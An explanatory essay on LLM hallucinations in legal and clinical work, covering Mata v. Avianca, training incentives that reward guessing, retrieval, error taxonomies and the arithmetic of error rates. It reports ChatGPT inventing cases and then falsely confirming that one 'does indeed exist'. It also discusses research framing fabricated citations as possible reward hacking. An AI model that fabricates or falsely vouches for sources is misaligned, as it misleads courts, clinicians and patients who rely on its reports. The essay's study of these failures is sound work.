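# Hallucinations and Useful Approximations: Judging AI Error Rates in Law and Medicine

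## Why language models give both invented and useful answers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and lawyers and doctors use them to find cases, draft briefs, write up consultations and suggest diagnoses. Some of the output is false. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model states as fact something that is untrue or that its claimed source does not support. A hallucination that invents something specific, such as a court case or an examination finding, is a fabrication. But much of the output is merely inexact in ways that professionals routinely accept from each other, such as a rough estimate or an incomplete list.

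The best-known fabrications come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a suit in the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted legal authority for the argument that a bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm had only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine".

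In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the judge, Castel (2023), describes what happened next. Schwartz's first prompt told the chatbot to argue the point, and it did so without citing a case. Later prompts demanded cases ("show me more cases"), and the chatbot produced them. Six of the decisions that reached the court did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a correctly formatted docket number and page reference and named three real judges. But the docket number belonged to another case, the page reference led to another court's decision, and one of the judges sat on a different circuit. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his firm, and the colleague who had signed the filing without looking up the cases. Much of the fault lay in what the lawyers did after Avianca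 reported that it could not find the decisions. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up then.

An emergency doctor might enter the details of a patient with sudden chest pain and ask for possible causes. The system might list a heart attack, a clot in the lung, inflammation around the heart and acid reflux, but leave out a tear in the aorta. Such gaps are common enough. In a test on blood-disease cases, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), the model Mistral 3 Large scored 54.2% for its diagnoses and only 36.9% for its differentials, the lists of alternatives a doctor should consider. Graders give partial credit for incomplete lists. *ClinicalMC* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decisions, awards 75 points out of 100 to a list that has most of the key diagnoses and only minor errors or omissions, whereas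 an invented court case such as *Varghese* would get no partial credit.

### From likely words to likely citations

Both answers come out of the same loop. The program cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of small steps:

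P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model gets its probabilities from pretraining, in which developers run an enormous body of text through it and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Later, in post-training, they tune the model to answer questions and follow instructions. The model answers without looking anything up unless someone attaches a search tool.

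In a citation such as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), a model gets the abbreviation for the Federal Reporter and the format of the court and year right because thousands of real citations share them. No pattern determines which case begins on page 1339 of volume 925, but the model still fills that slot, like every other, with something likely. The chest-pain list turns out better because textbooks and case reports often connect chest pain with heart attacks, so the likely continuation is also the true one. A rarer cause is less likely to appear, so a sensible list can leave it out. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also runs the technical side of an AI company, calls such systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

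### Rare facts and exam scores

Later work on the causes of hallucination most often starts from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

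The first half supposes that the training text contains no falsehoods whatever, and asks whether a model would still produce some. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

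error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ invalid answers) − δ

where the sorting test is half valid statements and half random errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold. Both corrections are small in the cases that matter. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, and pretraining itself pushes δ down. So where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, a pretrained model has to produce false ones.

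Under this bound, the hallucination rate for arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far.

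Early legal evidence fits the one-off argument. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) reports on more than 200,000 queries put to each of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all long superseded. The models hallucinated less about the Supreme Court than about district courts, and less about prominent cases than obscure ones. Prominent cases may be easier in other ways too, so this supports the argument but doesn't prove it. Invented references are harder to explain this way. Scholars publicise their work, so most publications appear many times on web pages and in other people's bibliographies, and by the one-off argument models should get them right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a different mechanism, which is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. That is reasonable, but they say only that it "could be to blame".

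The second half of the argument is that post-training removes only some of these errors because most tests of language models reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always raises a model's expected score. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. Developers choose between versions of a model partly on such scores.

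The effect appears in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini answered more questions correctly, but a lawyer would be unlikely to prefer it because it also gave far more wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Whether a wrong answer lost three points or nine, all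 four scored below zero in their ordinary mode, so each would have done better by declining every question. Newer models have replaced these four, but the result is directly relevant to law and medicine, where one wrong answer can easily do more harm than several right ones do good.

### How far the explanation reaches

Simple arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's test scores. It is harder to establish whether this reward causes models to invent things, and later researchers are more cautious about it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions, a third of them on American case law, to twelve versions of freely downloadable models, some only pretrained and others also post-trained. A citation counted as fabricated if it matched no real work or if its details identified a different one. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the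 post-trained versions and lowered it in the pretrained ones, a gap of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer did not account for the gap. Similarly, the model in Schwartz's transcript gave no cases until he demanded them.

The result fits the theory that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but Naboulsi does not consider the theory proved. The study had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, and it did not. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the rest of the result, and the models were small. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, lists "rewards favor answering" as one of five hypotheses. Like Naboulsi, it calls for an experiment that varies the reward during training and compares the results.

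Missing knowledge does not explain every hallucination. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking, because the training text associates it with short distances, even though the person needs to bring the car. On 500 everyday questions designed to mislead models in this way, models from four companies erred between 3.6% and 36.4% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the models had all the facts they needed. Similarly, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in 16–47% of the hallucinations it examined in instruction-tuned models, the model had given substantial probability to the correct concept and still produced a wrong answer.

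According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer when uncertain. This is true, but a model that declines when uncertain also withholds correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Yona and her colleagues would rather the model answer and state its doubt, and they count an honestly hedged error as a hypothesis, not a hallucination. This approach suits the chest-pain list well but suits legal citations much less, because a court has no use for a brief that cites a case and says it may not exist.

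### What a search engine adds

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) directly addresses the rare-fact problem. A search program searches a collection of documents, such as court opinions or a patient's records, for passages that match the user's question, and copies the best matches into the prompt before the model writes its answer. The prompt can then contain the exact text of a decision that appeared only once in the training text, or never, and the reader can get a link to check it.

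The search can still miss the right passage or return one on a different point of law. The model can also misreport a passage it has been given. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* distinguishes *factuality* hallucinations, which contradict the real world, from *faithfulness* hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text. Giving a model more sources does not by itself prevent faithfulness hallucinations. Naboulsi cites published tests in which commercial legal tools still made errors even with access to a case-law database.

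Sometimes there is nothing to find. If no court has ever held that a bankruptcy stops the two-year clock, even a perfect search will return nothing, and the accuracy of the answer depends on whether the system reports that it found nothing or makes up a ruling. This is the same guessing problem that models have without search, and Kalai and colleagues say their analysis covers models with search too. Yona and colleagues add that a system needs a usable measure of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust what it finds over what it learned in training.

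### Rules of thumb

People also use shortcuts to answer hard questions, and psychologists have argued for half a century about how well this serves them. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that trades some accuracy for speed or simplicity. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman granted that heuristics are generally useful but concentrated on the errors they cause. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asked what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Such errors are systematic, meaning that they lean in a predictable direction, so asking more people does not cancel them out. The car-wash answers are errors of this type because they come from applying a cue that usually works to the kind of case where it fails.

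The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer took the other side. He and Daniel Goldstein described a rule called take-the-best. Someone using it to judge which of two cities is larger checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether one city is the capital. They decide by the first clue that tells the cities apart and ignore the rest. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs every clue, on 20 prediction problems. Regression did slightly better on the data used to set it up, by 77% to 75%. Take-the-best did better on fresh data, by 71% to 68%, because regression had been partly fitted to noise. The two schools disagree about how well people reason in general, but on either view a heuristic's usefulness depends on where someone uses it.

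Medicine has rules of this sort with known error rates. Under the Ottawa ankle rules, a doctor orders an X-ray of an injured ankle only if there is pain near the ankle bones and the patient either is tender at certain points on them or cannot take four steps. Lucas Bachmann and colleagues pooled 27 studies in 2003 and found that the Ottawa rules, which also cover the middle of the foot, catch almost every fracture and should prevent 30–40% of unnecessary X-rays. Doctors who follow the rules still X-ray many unbroken ankles, but that is less harmful than missing a fracture. The law's rules of thumb are rougher. American injury lawyers and insurance adjusters have long made a first estimate of a claim's value by multiplying the medical bills by some number, often three. The result would be useless as proof of damages in court, but it is good enough as an opening figure in a negotiation, where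 the other side will push back anyway.

A doctor who uses the ankle rules can find out how often they miss a fracture, which way they tend to err, and what happens to a patient who goes home with a broken bone. Schwartz had no comparable information about ChatGPT's errors. If a vendor now offers a system that is right 98 or 99 times in 100, what must a lawyer or doctor know about the one or two errors before calling it good enough?

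## Telling an invention from a usable approximation

Two systems can each be right 98 times in 100 and differ completely in the other two. One might value an injury claim at $40,000 to $80,000 when it later settles for $85,000, while the other supplies a court decision that no court ever issued. A lawyer or doctor therefore has to sort the errors before counting them. Four questions do most of the sorting:

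- Does the output assert a particular thing that either exists or does not, such as a court case, a quotation or a test result?
- Does the reader know roughly how far off it is likely to be?
- Does the wording show that it is an estimate?
- Can the reader trace it to its basis and correct it?

The question of existence comes first because some things cannot be nearly right. An estimate of $80,000 can be off by $5,000, but a citation either leads to the case it names or it doesn't. If the output refers to a specific thing that does not exist, it is a fabrication, whatever the answers to the other questions. If the thing does exist, the output may still misdescribe it. If the output does not claim that any such thing exists, it is a useful approximation when the answer to every other question is yes, and each no is a reason for caution.

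Cautious wording helps with estimates but does little for inventions. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding tasks that nobody could complete, either because they were theoretically impossible or because they relied on something that sounded real but did not exist. Sometimes a model warned of the problem and then attempted the task anyway. Such warnings accompanied 29% of the hallucinations from the three models that hallucinated least and 4% of those from the two oldest. The warning helps a programmer, but the code still depends on something that doesn't exist. Even the best models usually gave no warning when they hallucinated, so confident wording is little evidence that an answer is right.

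Tracing a statement to its source is easier when the software supplies links. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries of heart-failure patients' records in which key details link back to the original documents. In a small pilot, doctors who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate. But a link is useful only if the reader opens it, and the linked document may not support the statement.

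### A pair from each profession

Suppose a lawyer asks a model what a knee injury with $20,000 in medical bills might settle for. The model multiplies the bills by two and by four and answers "roughly $40,000 to $80,000, if liability is clear". The answer cites no particular case or document. It is openly an estimate, and the lawyer can see the multiplier and change it. The estimate is tolerable as an opening figure, although the range, which looks like a measure of uncertainty, may rest only on custom and not show how large the error is likely to be.

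If the same lawyer asks for authority and gets *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, none of this applies. The citation is exact, so nothing marks it as a guess. No one can correct it by adjusting a number, because it doesn't approximate any real decision. The lawyer can only delete it and start the research again.

The medical pair is closer, because both outputs are numbers. Laboratories rarely measure directly how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. They estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with age and sex. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL, the formula now standard in the United States is

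estimated filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

A 60-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2 gets an estimated kidney filtration rate of 52 millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Lesley Inker and colleagues published the formula in 2021, and its results came within 30% of a direct measurement for more than 85% of the people they tested it on. Her true figure is therefore most likely between about 40 and 74, which could mean anything from a mild loss of function to a fairly serious one. A doctor can still conclude that her kidneys are very unlikely to be failing and that the test is worth repeating. For a decision that needs more accuracy, such as whether to accept a living kidney donor, doctors can order the direct measurement.

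Now suppose nobody took blood, and the software wrote "creatinine 1.2 mg/dL" in the note because such notes usually contain a creatinine. The invented result looks more precise than the estimate, but nobody can say how far off it is likely to be, because it did not come from the patient, whose real level could be 0.8 or 4. Anyone who puts it into the formula will get 52 again, but the formula's published accuracy will no longer apply.

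*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, describes one study that counted the scores models invented on a standard 30-point test of memory and thinking. GPT-4 invented 3 and LLaMA-2 invented 27, though both models have long been superseded. A wrong score on that test can change which stage of the disease a patient is assigned. Only one other study in the review counted invented or false answers.

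### When an estimate becomes a record

An acceptable estimate can turn into a fabrication without any change to the number. "Estimated filtration rate 52" is a useful approximation, but "filtration rate measured at 52" reports a measurement that nobody made. Likewise, "$40,000 to $80,000" is a reasonable guess at a claim's value, but "local juries have awarded $40,000 to $80,000 for this injury" is a claim about actual verdicts. Later readers will give a measurement or a verdict more weight than a guess, and will have no reason to check its source.

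Putting quotation marks around a good paraphrase makes it false. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, changed a court's statement that a dispute "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". The new wording is a good paraphrase, but presenting it as a quotation attributes to a judge words the judge never wrote.

Removing the made-up details can also turn an invention into a usable approximation. Schwartz could have used a reply such as "there may be appeals court decisions on whether bankruptcy pauses the time limit", because it names no decision and leaves the reader to search for one.

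### Sorting legal errors

Not every legal error is an invention. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) sort the answers of legal research tools by correctness and groundedness. An answer is correct if it is accurate and relevant, and incorrect if any of it is false. A tool that gives no relevant answer has refused. Groundedness applies to correct answers and depends on their citations. Asked whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, a tool might answer yes and cite *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which is correct and grounded. The same answer would be ungrounded if it had no citation, and misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, the decision behind the warning police give suspects.

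Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They reasonably classify refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete, because these make no false claim.

The scheme used by Magesh and colleagues catches errors that a check for invented cases would miss. When they asked the tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. Another answer applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a real case that described the old test but had not itself been overturned. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because a reader has to open the source and understand it to notice the error. The scheme is weaker on omissions, because it counts a partial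 answer as correct if everything in it is true. A tool could therefore leave out an important exception and still pass.

Liu and colleagues identified five types of citation error in court filings, then planted errors of the same types in real briefs to test whether software could find them.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | A plaintiff without a lawyer, in Nevada, cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
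| Mismatched case name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | A Pennsylvania filing gave *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not contain the point | A planted error changed page 514 to page 511 |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | A Colorado filing quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on punishing bad-faith conduct, in words the decision does not contain |
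| Misrepresented content | The case exists but does not support the point | A Pennsylvania filing cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, which the case does not discuss |

Non-existent citations and invented quotations are plainly fabrications, and misrepresented content is misgrounding. A wrong page number is closer to a slip, because the case exists and a reader who finds nothing on page 511 will probably find the passage three pages later. The evidence for this type is also thinner. Liu and colleagues mention a lawyer who gave no page number at all, which is a different fault. Lawyers also made citation errors before chatbots existed, and the checking software found several in older briefs to state supreme courts. A single "citation error rate" that covers all five types could therefore describe either a system that makes minor slips or a dangerous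 one.

### Sorting errors in clinical notes

The usual reference source for a medical note is the consultation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare notes written by GPT-4, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of mock consultations. Anything in a note that the transcript did not support counted as a hallucination. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, a company whose own product used prompts like the ones given to GPT-4.

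They divide hallucinations into four types. Suppose a patient comes in with a cough. If the note mentions a chest X-ray that nobody discussed, that is a fabrication. If the patient reported a penicillin allergy and the note reads "no allergies", the error is a negation. The note makes a causality error if it attributes the cough to smoking when the doctor never made the connection. A contextual error mixes in an unrelated topic, for instance by listing an old knee injury among the symptoms of the cough. They group omissions separately, by whether the missing information is about the current problem, the patient's background (such as past illnesses, medicines and allergies), or the explanations and plan.

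Each error is also graded as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. This grade is separate from the type of error because an omission can do more harm than a hallucination. A missing allergy can kill a patient who then gets the wrong antibiotic, while an invented remark about the weather does no harm. In the GPT-4 notes, however, hallucinations were more often major, at 44% compared with about 17% of omissions.

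Checking a note only against the transcript misses errors that were already in the conversation. If the doctor states the wrong dose and the software copies it faithfully, Asgari and colleagues would find no hallucination. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any case in which a model generates misleading medical content. That definition would include the copied dose but might exclude the remark about the weather. Transcript support is the better test for an AI scribe, whose job is to record the visit, but the broader definition makes more sense for a system that gives medical advice.

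### The normal examination

The case is harder when the recording of the visit contains nothing about an examination but the draft note reads "lungs clear, examination normal". The recording would be the same whether the doctor listened to the patient's chest and heard nothing unusual, never listened, or heard a crackle and meant to type it in later.

Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, separates what someone observed, inferred and verified, and adds that "unverified is not false". This improves on a simple true-or-false label. The sentence about the lungs reads as an observation, but the software inferred it, perhaps from the doctor's failure to mention a problem or from the many notes in which those words follow a mention of a cough. Nobody has verified it. It may be true, but the note is still wrong to present it as an observation.

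An inference that is usually right can still be an invention when software records it as an examination finding. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients with a cough have clear lungs. Software that wrote "lungs clear" for all of them would be right 90% of the time, but wrong about all ten patients for whom the examination mattered. "Most patients with a cough have clear lungs" is a sound approximation, but "lungs clear" in one patient's record means that a doctor listened to that patient's chest with a stethoscope.

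The line is a fabrication when the software drafts it, and it stays one until somebody with knowledge of the examination confirms it. A doctor who remembers listening can keep the sentence as a record of a real observation, but one who signs without remembering has verified nothing, and a colleague reading the note next month cannot tell whether the doctor remembered. Leaving a visible gap is safer. Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 to write "NOT MENTIONED" where the transcript had no information, and in a later version to mark a problem's status as unknown. That later prompt also asked for all the important negative findings that the doctor had elicited. Doctors want these in a note, but asking for them risks producing negative findings that nobody elicited. In one comparison, though, notes that clinicians wrote by hand contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's.

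### Is it all guesswork?

Some critics would say that sorting a chatbot's true answers from its false ones is pointless, because both are guesses. Glassner, in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, points out that a chatbot produces all its text in the same way.

Glassner is right about the process, but none of the four questions is about how the output came about. They separate a real citation from an invented one because only the real one leads to a decision a judge can read. The kidney formula is also a guess in some sense, but it is usable because somebody compared its results with direct measurements.

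Guesses also differ in how stable they are. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of asking a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The answer depended on the random number the program used to choose among likely words. Asking several times exposes this instability, but not an error that the model learned from its training text and repeats every time.

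The objection holds only as a warning about true outputs. A correct citation from a model without a search tool is no evidence that anything checked it. Readers have to trace correct citations too, because they look just like incorrect ones.

### The word "hallucination"

Another complaint is that "hallucination" is the wrong word, because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. Many doctors prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with a plausible story and no intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) made an early case for it in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, and Vannacci (2026) argues in *Borrowing Carefully* that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception.

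"Confabulation" describes an invented court case better than "hallucination" does, but it fits AI scribes less neatly. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) apply "confabulation" to chatbots but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition, where a program can insert words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or unclear speech. A scribe that first transcribes a visit and then writes the note can make both kinds of error. De Boer and colleagues add that the AI systems resemble patients only in behaviour, and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

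The larger problem is that researchers have already given "confabulation" conflicting technical meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for a wrong answer that persists whatever the settings. A hospital that asked a vendor for its confabulation rate could get a figure for either kind of error.

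The third candidate is "bullshit", which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed in 2024, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for the truth. Under Frankfurt's definition, as quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, bullshit "need not be false", so the word covers a chatbot's correct citations as well as its invented ones. It may describe chatbots fairly, but it cannot help a lawyer decide which citations to delete. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) also relays a reply from Gunkel and Coghlan, who note that people who prefer "bullshit" often object to describing machines in human terms but do so themselves by using the word.

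"Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but courts, vendors and most researchers use it, and how they define it matters more than the word itself. Magesh and colleagues found that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the term only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for plausible answers that are "completely false". LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school segregation, would have a hallucination rate of zero. A law firm that asks two vendors for their hallucination rates should first ask what each counts as a hallucination.

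## Calculating what a small error rate costs

Suppose a vendor defines "hallucination" and reports that 1% of its system's statements are hallucinations. A legal memo or clinical note contains many statements, so the share of documents with at least one hallucination will be much higher than 1%.

### From one claim to a whole document

A claim that has probability p of being wrong has probability 1 − p of being right. If errors are independent of each other, like separate rolls of a die, the chance that all n claims in a document are right is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one error is therefore

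P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula turns a claim-level error rate (the share of statements that are wrong) into an answer-level error rate (the share of answers or documents that contain an error). *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations in industrial use, gives the example of ten items that are each 90% likely to be right. All ten are right only 35% of the time. For 100 claims that are each 99% likely to be right, the figure is almost the same, at 37%.

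The calculation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in the roughly 9% of tokens that depend on distant context or general knowledge, such as factual claims and logical connectives. This is a good reason to use the number of claims for n rather than the number of words. Errors can also lead to more errors. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models performed repetitive tasks with one right answer at each step, and their accuracy fell faster with length than a constant error rate would produce. The accumulation factor, the study's measure of this effect, ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. A factor of 1.01 would make the error rate per step nearly three times as high in a task of 100 steps, so a rate measured on short answers may be too low for long ones.

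At a fixed error rate, clustering makes a fully correct document more likely. Ten errors across 100 documents can affect as many as ten documents or as few as one. However the errors are distributed, the share of documents with an error lies between p and n × p. *Toward Epistemic Stability* suggests that clustering can make a fully correct output less likely than the formula implies, but this is true only if the cascade of errors also raises the average rate.

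### A test on eight legal systems

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined eight systems that search legal texts before answering. Each paired one of two search methods, BM25 (which matches keywords) or E5 (which matches meaning), with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Software split the answers into claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. A claim counted as hallucinated if the reference texts did not support it, even if they did not contradict it.

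BM25 paired with GPT-5, a model from August 2025, did best overall. Its GDPR answers averaged 17.9 claims, and 1.5% of the claims were hallucinated. The formula gives 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24% of answers with at least one hallucination, and the measured figure was 20.1%. Its civil code answers were shorter, averaging 7.5 claims, and 1.2% of the claims were hallucinated. For these answers, the formula gives 8.7%, and the measured figure was 8.3%.

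| System | Questions | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers affected (formula) | Answers affected (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | GDPR | 13.5 | 2.9% | 33% | 30.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | GDPR | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| E5 + Llama 3 8B | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 9% | 8.3% |
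| BM25 + Llama 3 8B | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 45.8% |

The formula's predictions are a few points off for the better systems and far too high for the worst ones. The table also shows why both rates are needed. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 had half the claim-level rate of E5 with GPT-4, but the same share of its answers contained a hallucination because it made more than twice as many claims per answer.

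The close match for GPT-5 on the GDPR is partly luck. Its 30 affected answers contained 51 hallucinated claims: 15 answers had one, 11 had two, three had three and one had five. If the 51 claims had been spread at random over all 149 answers, about 43 answers would have had at least one, and only about seven would have had more than one. The 1.5% is also an average of the rates for each answer, so an answer with two claims counts as much as one with forty. Pooling all the claims gives a rate of about 1.9%, from which the formula predicts that 29% of answers would contain a hallucination, well above the 20.1% that Das and colleagues measured.

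Errors probably cluster partly because a mistake early in an answer leads to others. For example, one question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems based their answers on this false premise.

A stricter count includes only claims that the evidence contradicts. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, this lowers the claim-level rate from 1.5% to 0.9% and the answer-level rate from 20.1% to 10.7%. A lawyer who can tolerate unsupported statements but not false ones might consider the system almost twice as good. On the civil code, however, the stricter count is higher than the ordinary one, at 6.1% of claims and 16.6% of answers. That is impossible if contradicted claims are a subset of unsupported ones, so the two counts must use different comparisons or faulty labels.

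Some of the labels may well be wrong. A companion paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), compared the labelling software with a legal expert. On the GDPR the software found one of seven real contradictions, and about 37 of the 38 claims it flagged were false alarms. On the civil code it found eight of 24 and raised 25 false alarms. It recognised supported claims much better, so the ordinary figures are more reliable than the strict ones.

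The low rates also depend on the questions, which GPT-4 drafted for the main test. When a legal expert wrote 71 new questions on each law, the GPT-5 system's claim-level error rate rose from 1.5% to 7.2% on the GDPR and from 1.2% to 11.8% on the civil code. The share of GDPR answers with at least one error barely changed, at 22.5%, because the new answers were much shorter. On the civil code, that share quadrupled to 33.8%.

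### A brief with 30 citations

For a court filing, the natural unit is the citation. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT models draft legal documents and found that between 1.23% of citations (a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o) and 6.57% (GPT-5.1, from late 2025) named a case that did not exist or did not match its reference. In a brief with 30 citations, the formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.0123)^30 = 31%

1 − (1 − 0.0657)^30 = 87%

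Even at the lower rate, nearly a third of briefs would contain a false citation. That share could be lower if errors cluster in certain briefs, but it can't exceed n × p, which is 37%, however the errors are distributed. A system that gets 99% of citations right would produce at least one error in 26% of such briefs, and one that gets 98% right would do so in 45%.

Thirty citations is a modest number for a brief. Liu and colleagues downloaded 323 briefs from federal appeals courts to build their test of checking software. The briefs contained 27,949 citations, or about 87 each. With 87 citations per brief and an error rate of 1.23%, about two-thirds of briefs would contain at least one error.

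A firm can also start from the result it wants. Solving the formula for p gives

p = 1 − (share of clean briefs)^(1/n)

For 99% of 30-citation briefs to contain no citation errors, the error rate per citation, p, must be no higher than 0.0335%, or about one in 3,000. That is nearly 40 times lower than the best rate Liu and colleagues found. It is also hard to prove, since showing it with 95% confidence would take about 9,000 citations in a row without an error. This requirement assumes that nobody checks the citations. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, the system's error rate can be ten times higher, or about one in 300.

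### Putting a price on errors

The share of clean briefs treats every error as equally bad. To compare a page-number slip with an invented case, or a brief with a prescription, a user has to bring in what each error costs:

expected loss = n × p × (1 − d) × C

Here d is the detection rate, the share of errors that someone catches before they do harm, and C is the average cost of an error that gets through. Clustering does not affect this formula, because the average number of errors per document is n × p whether they come singly or in groups.

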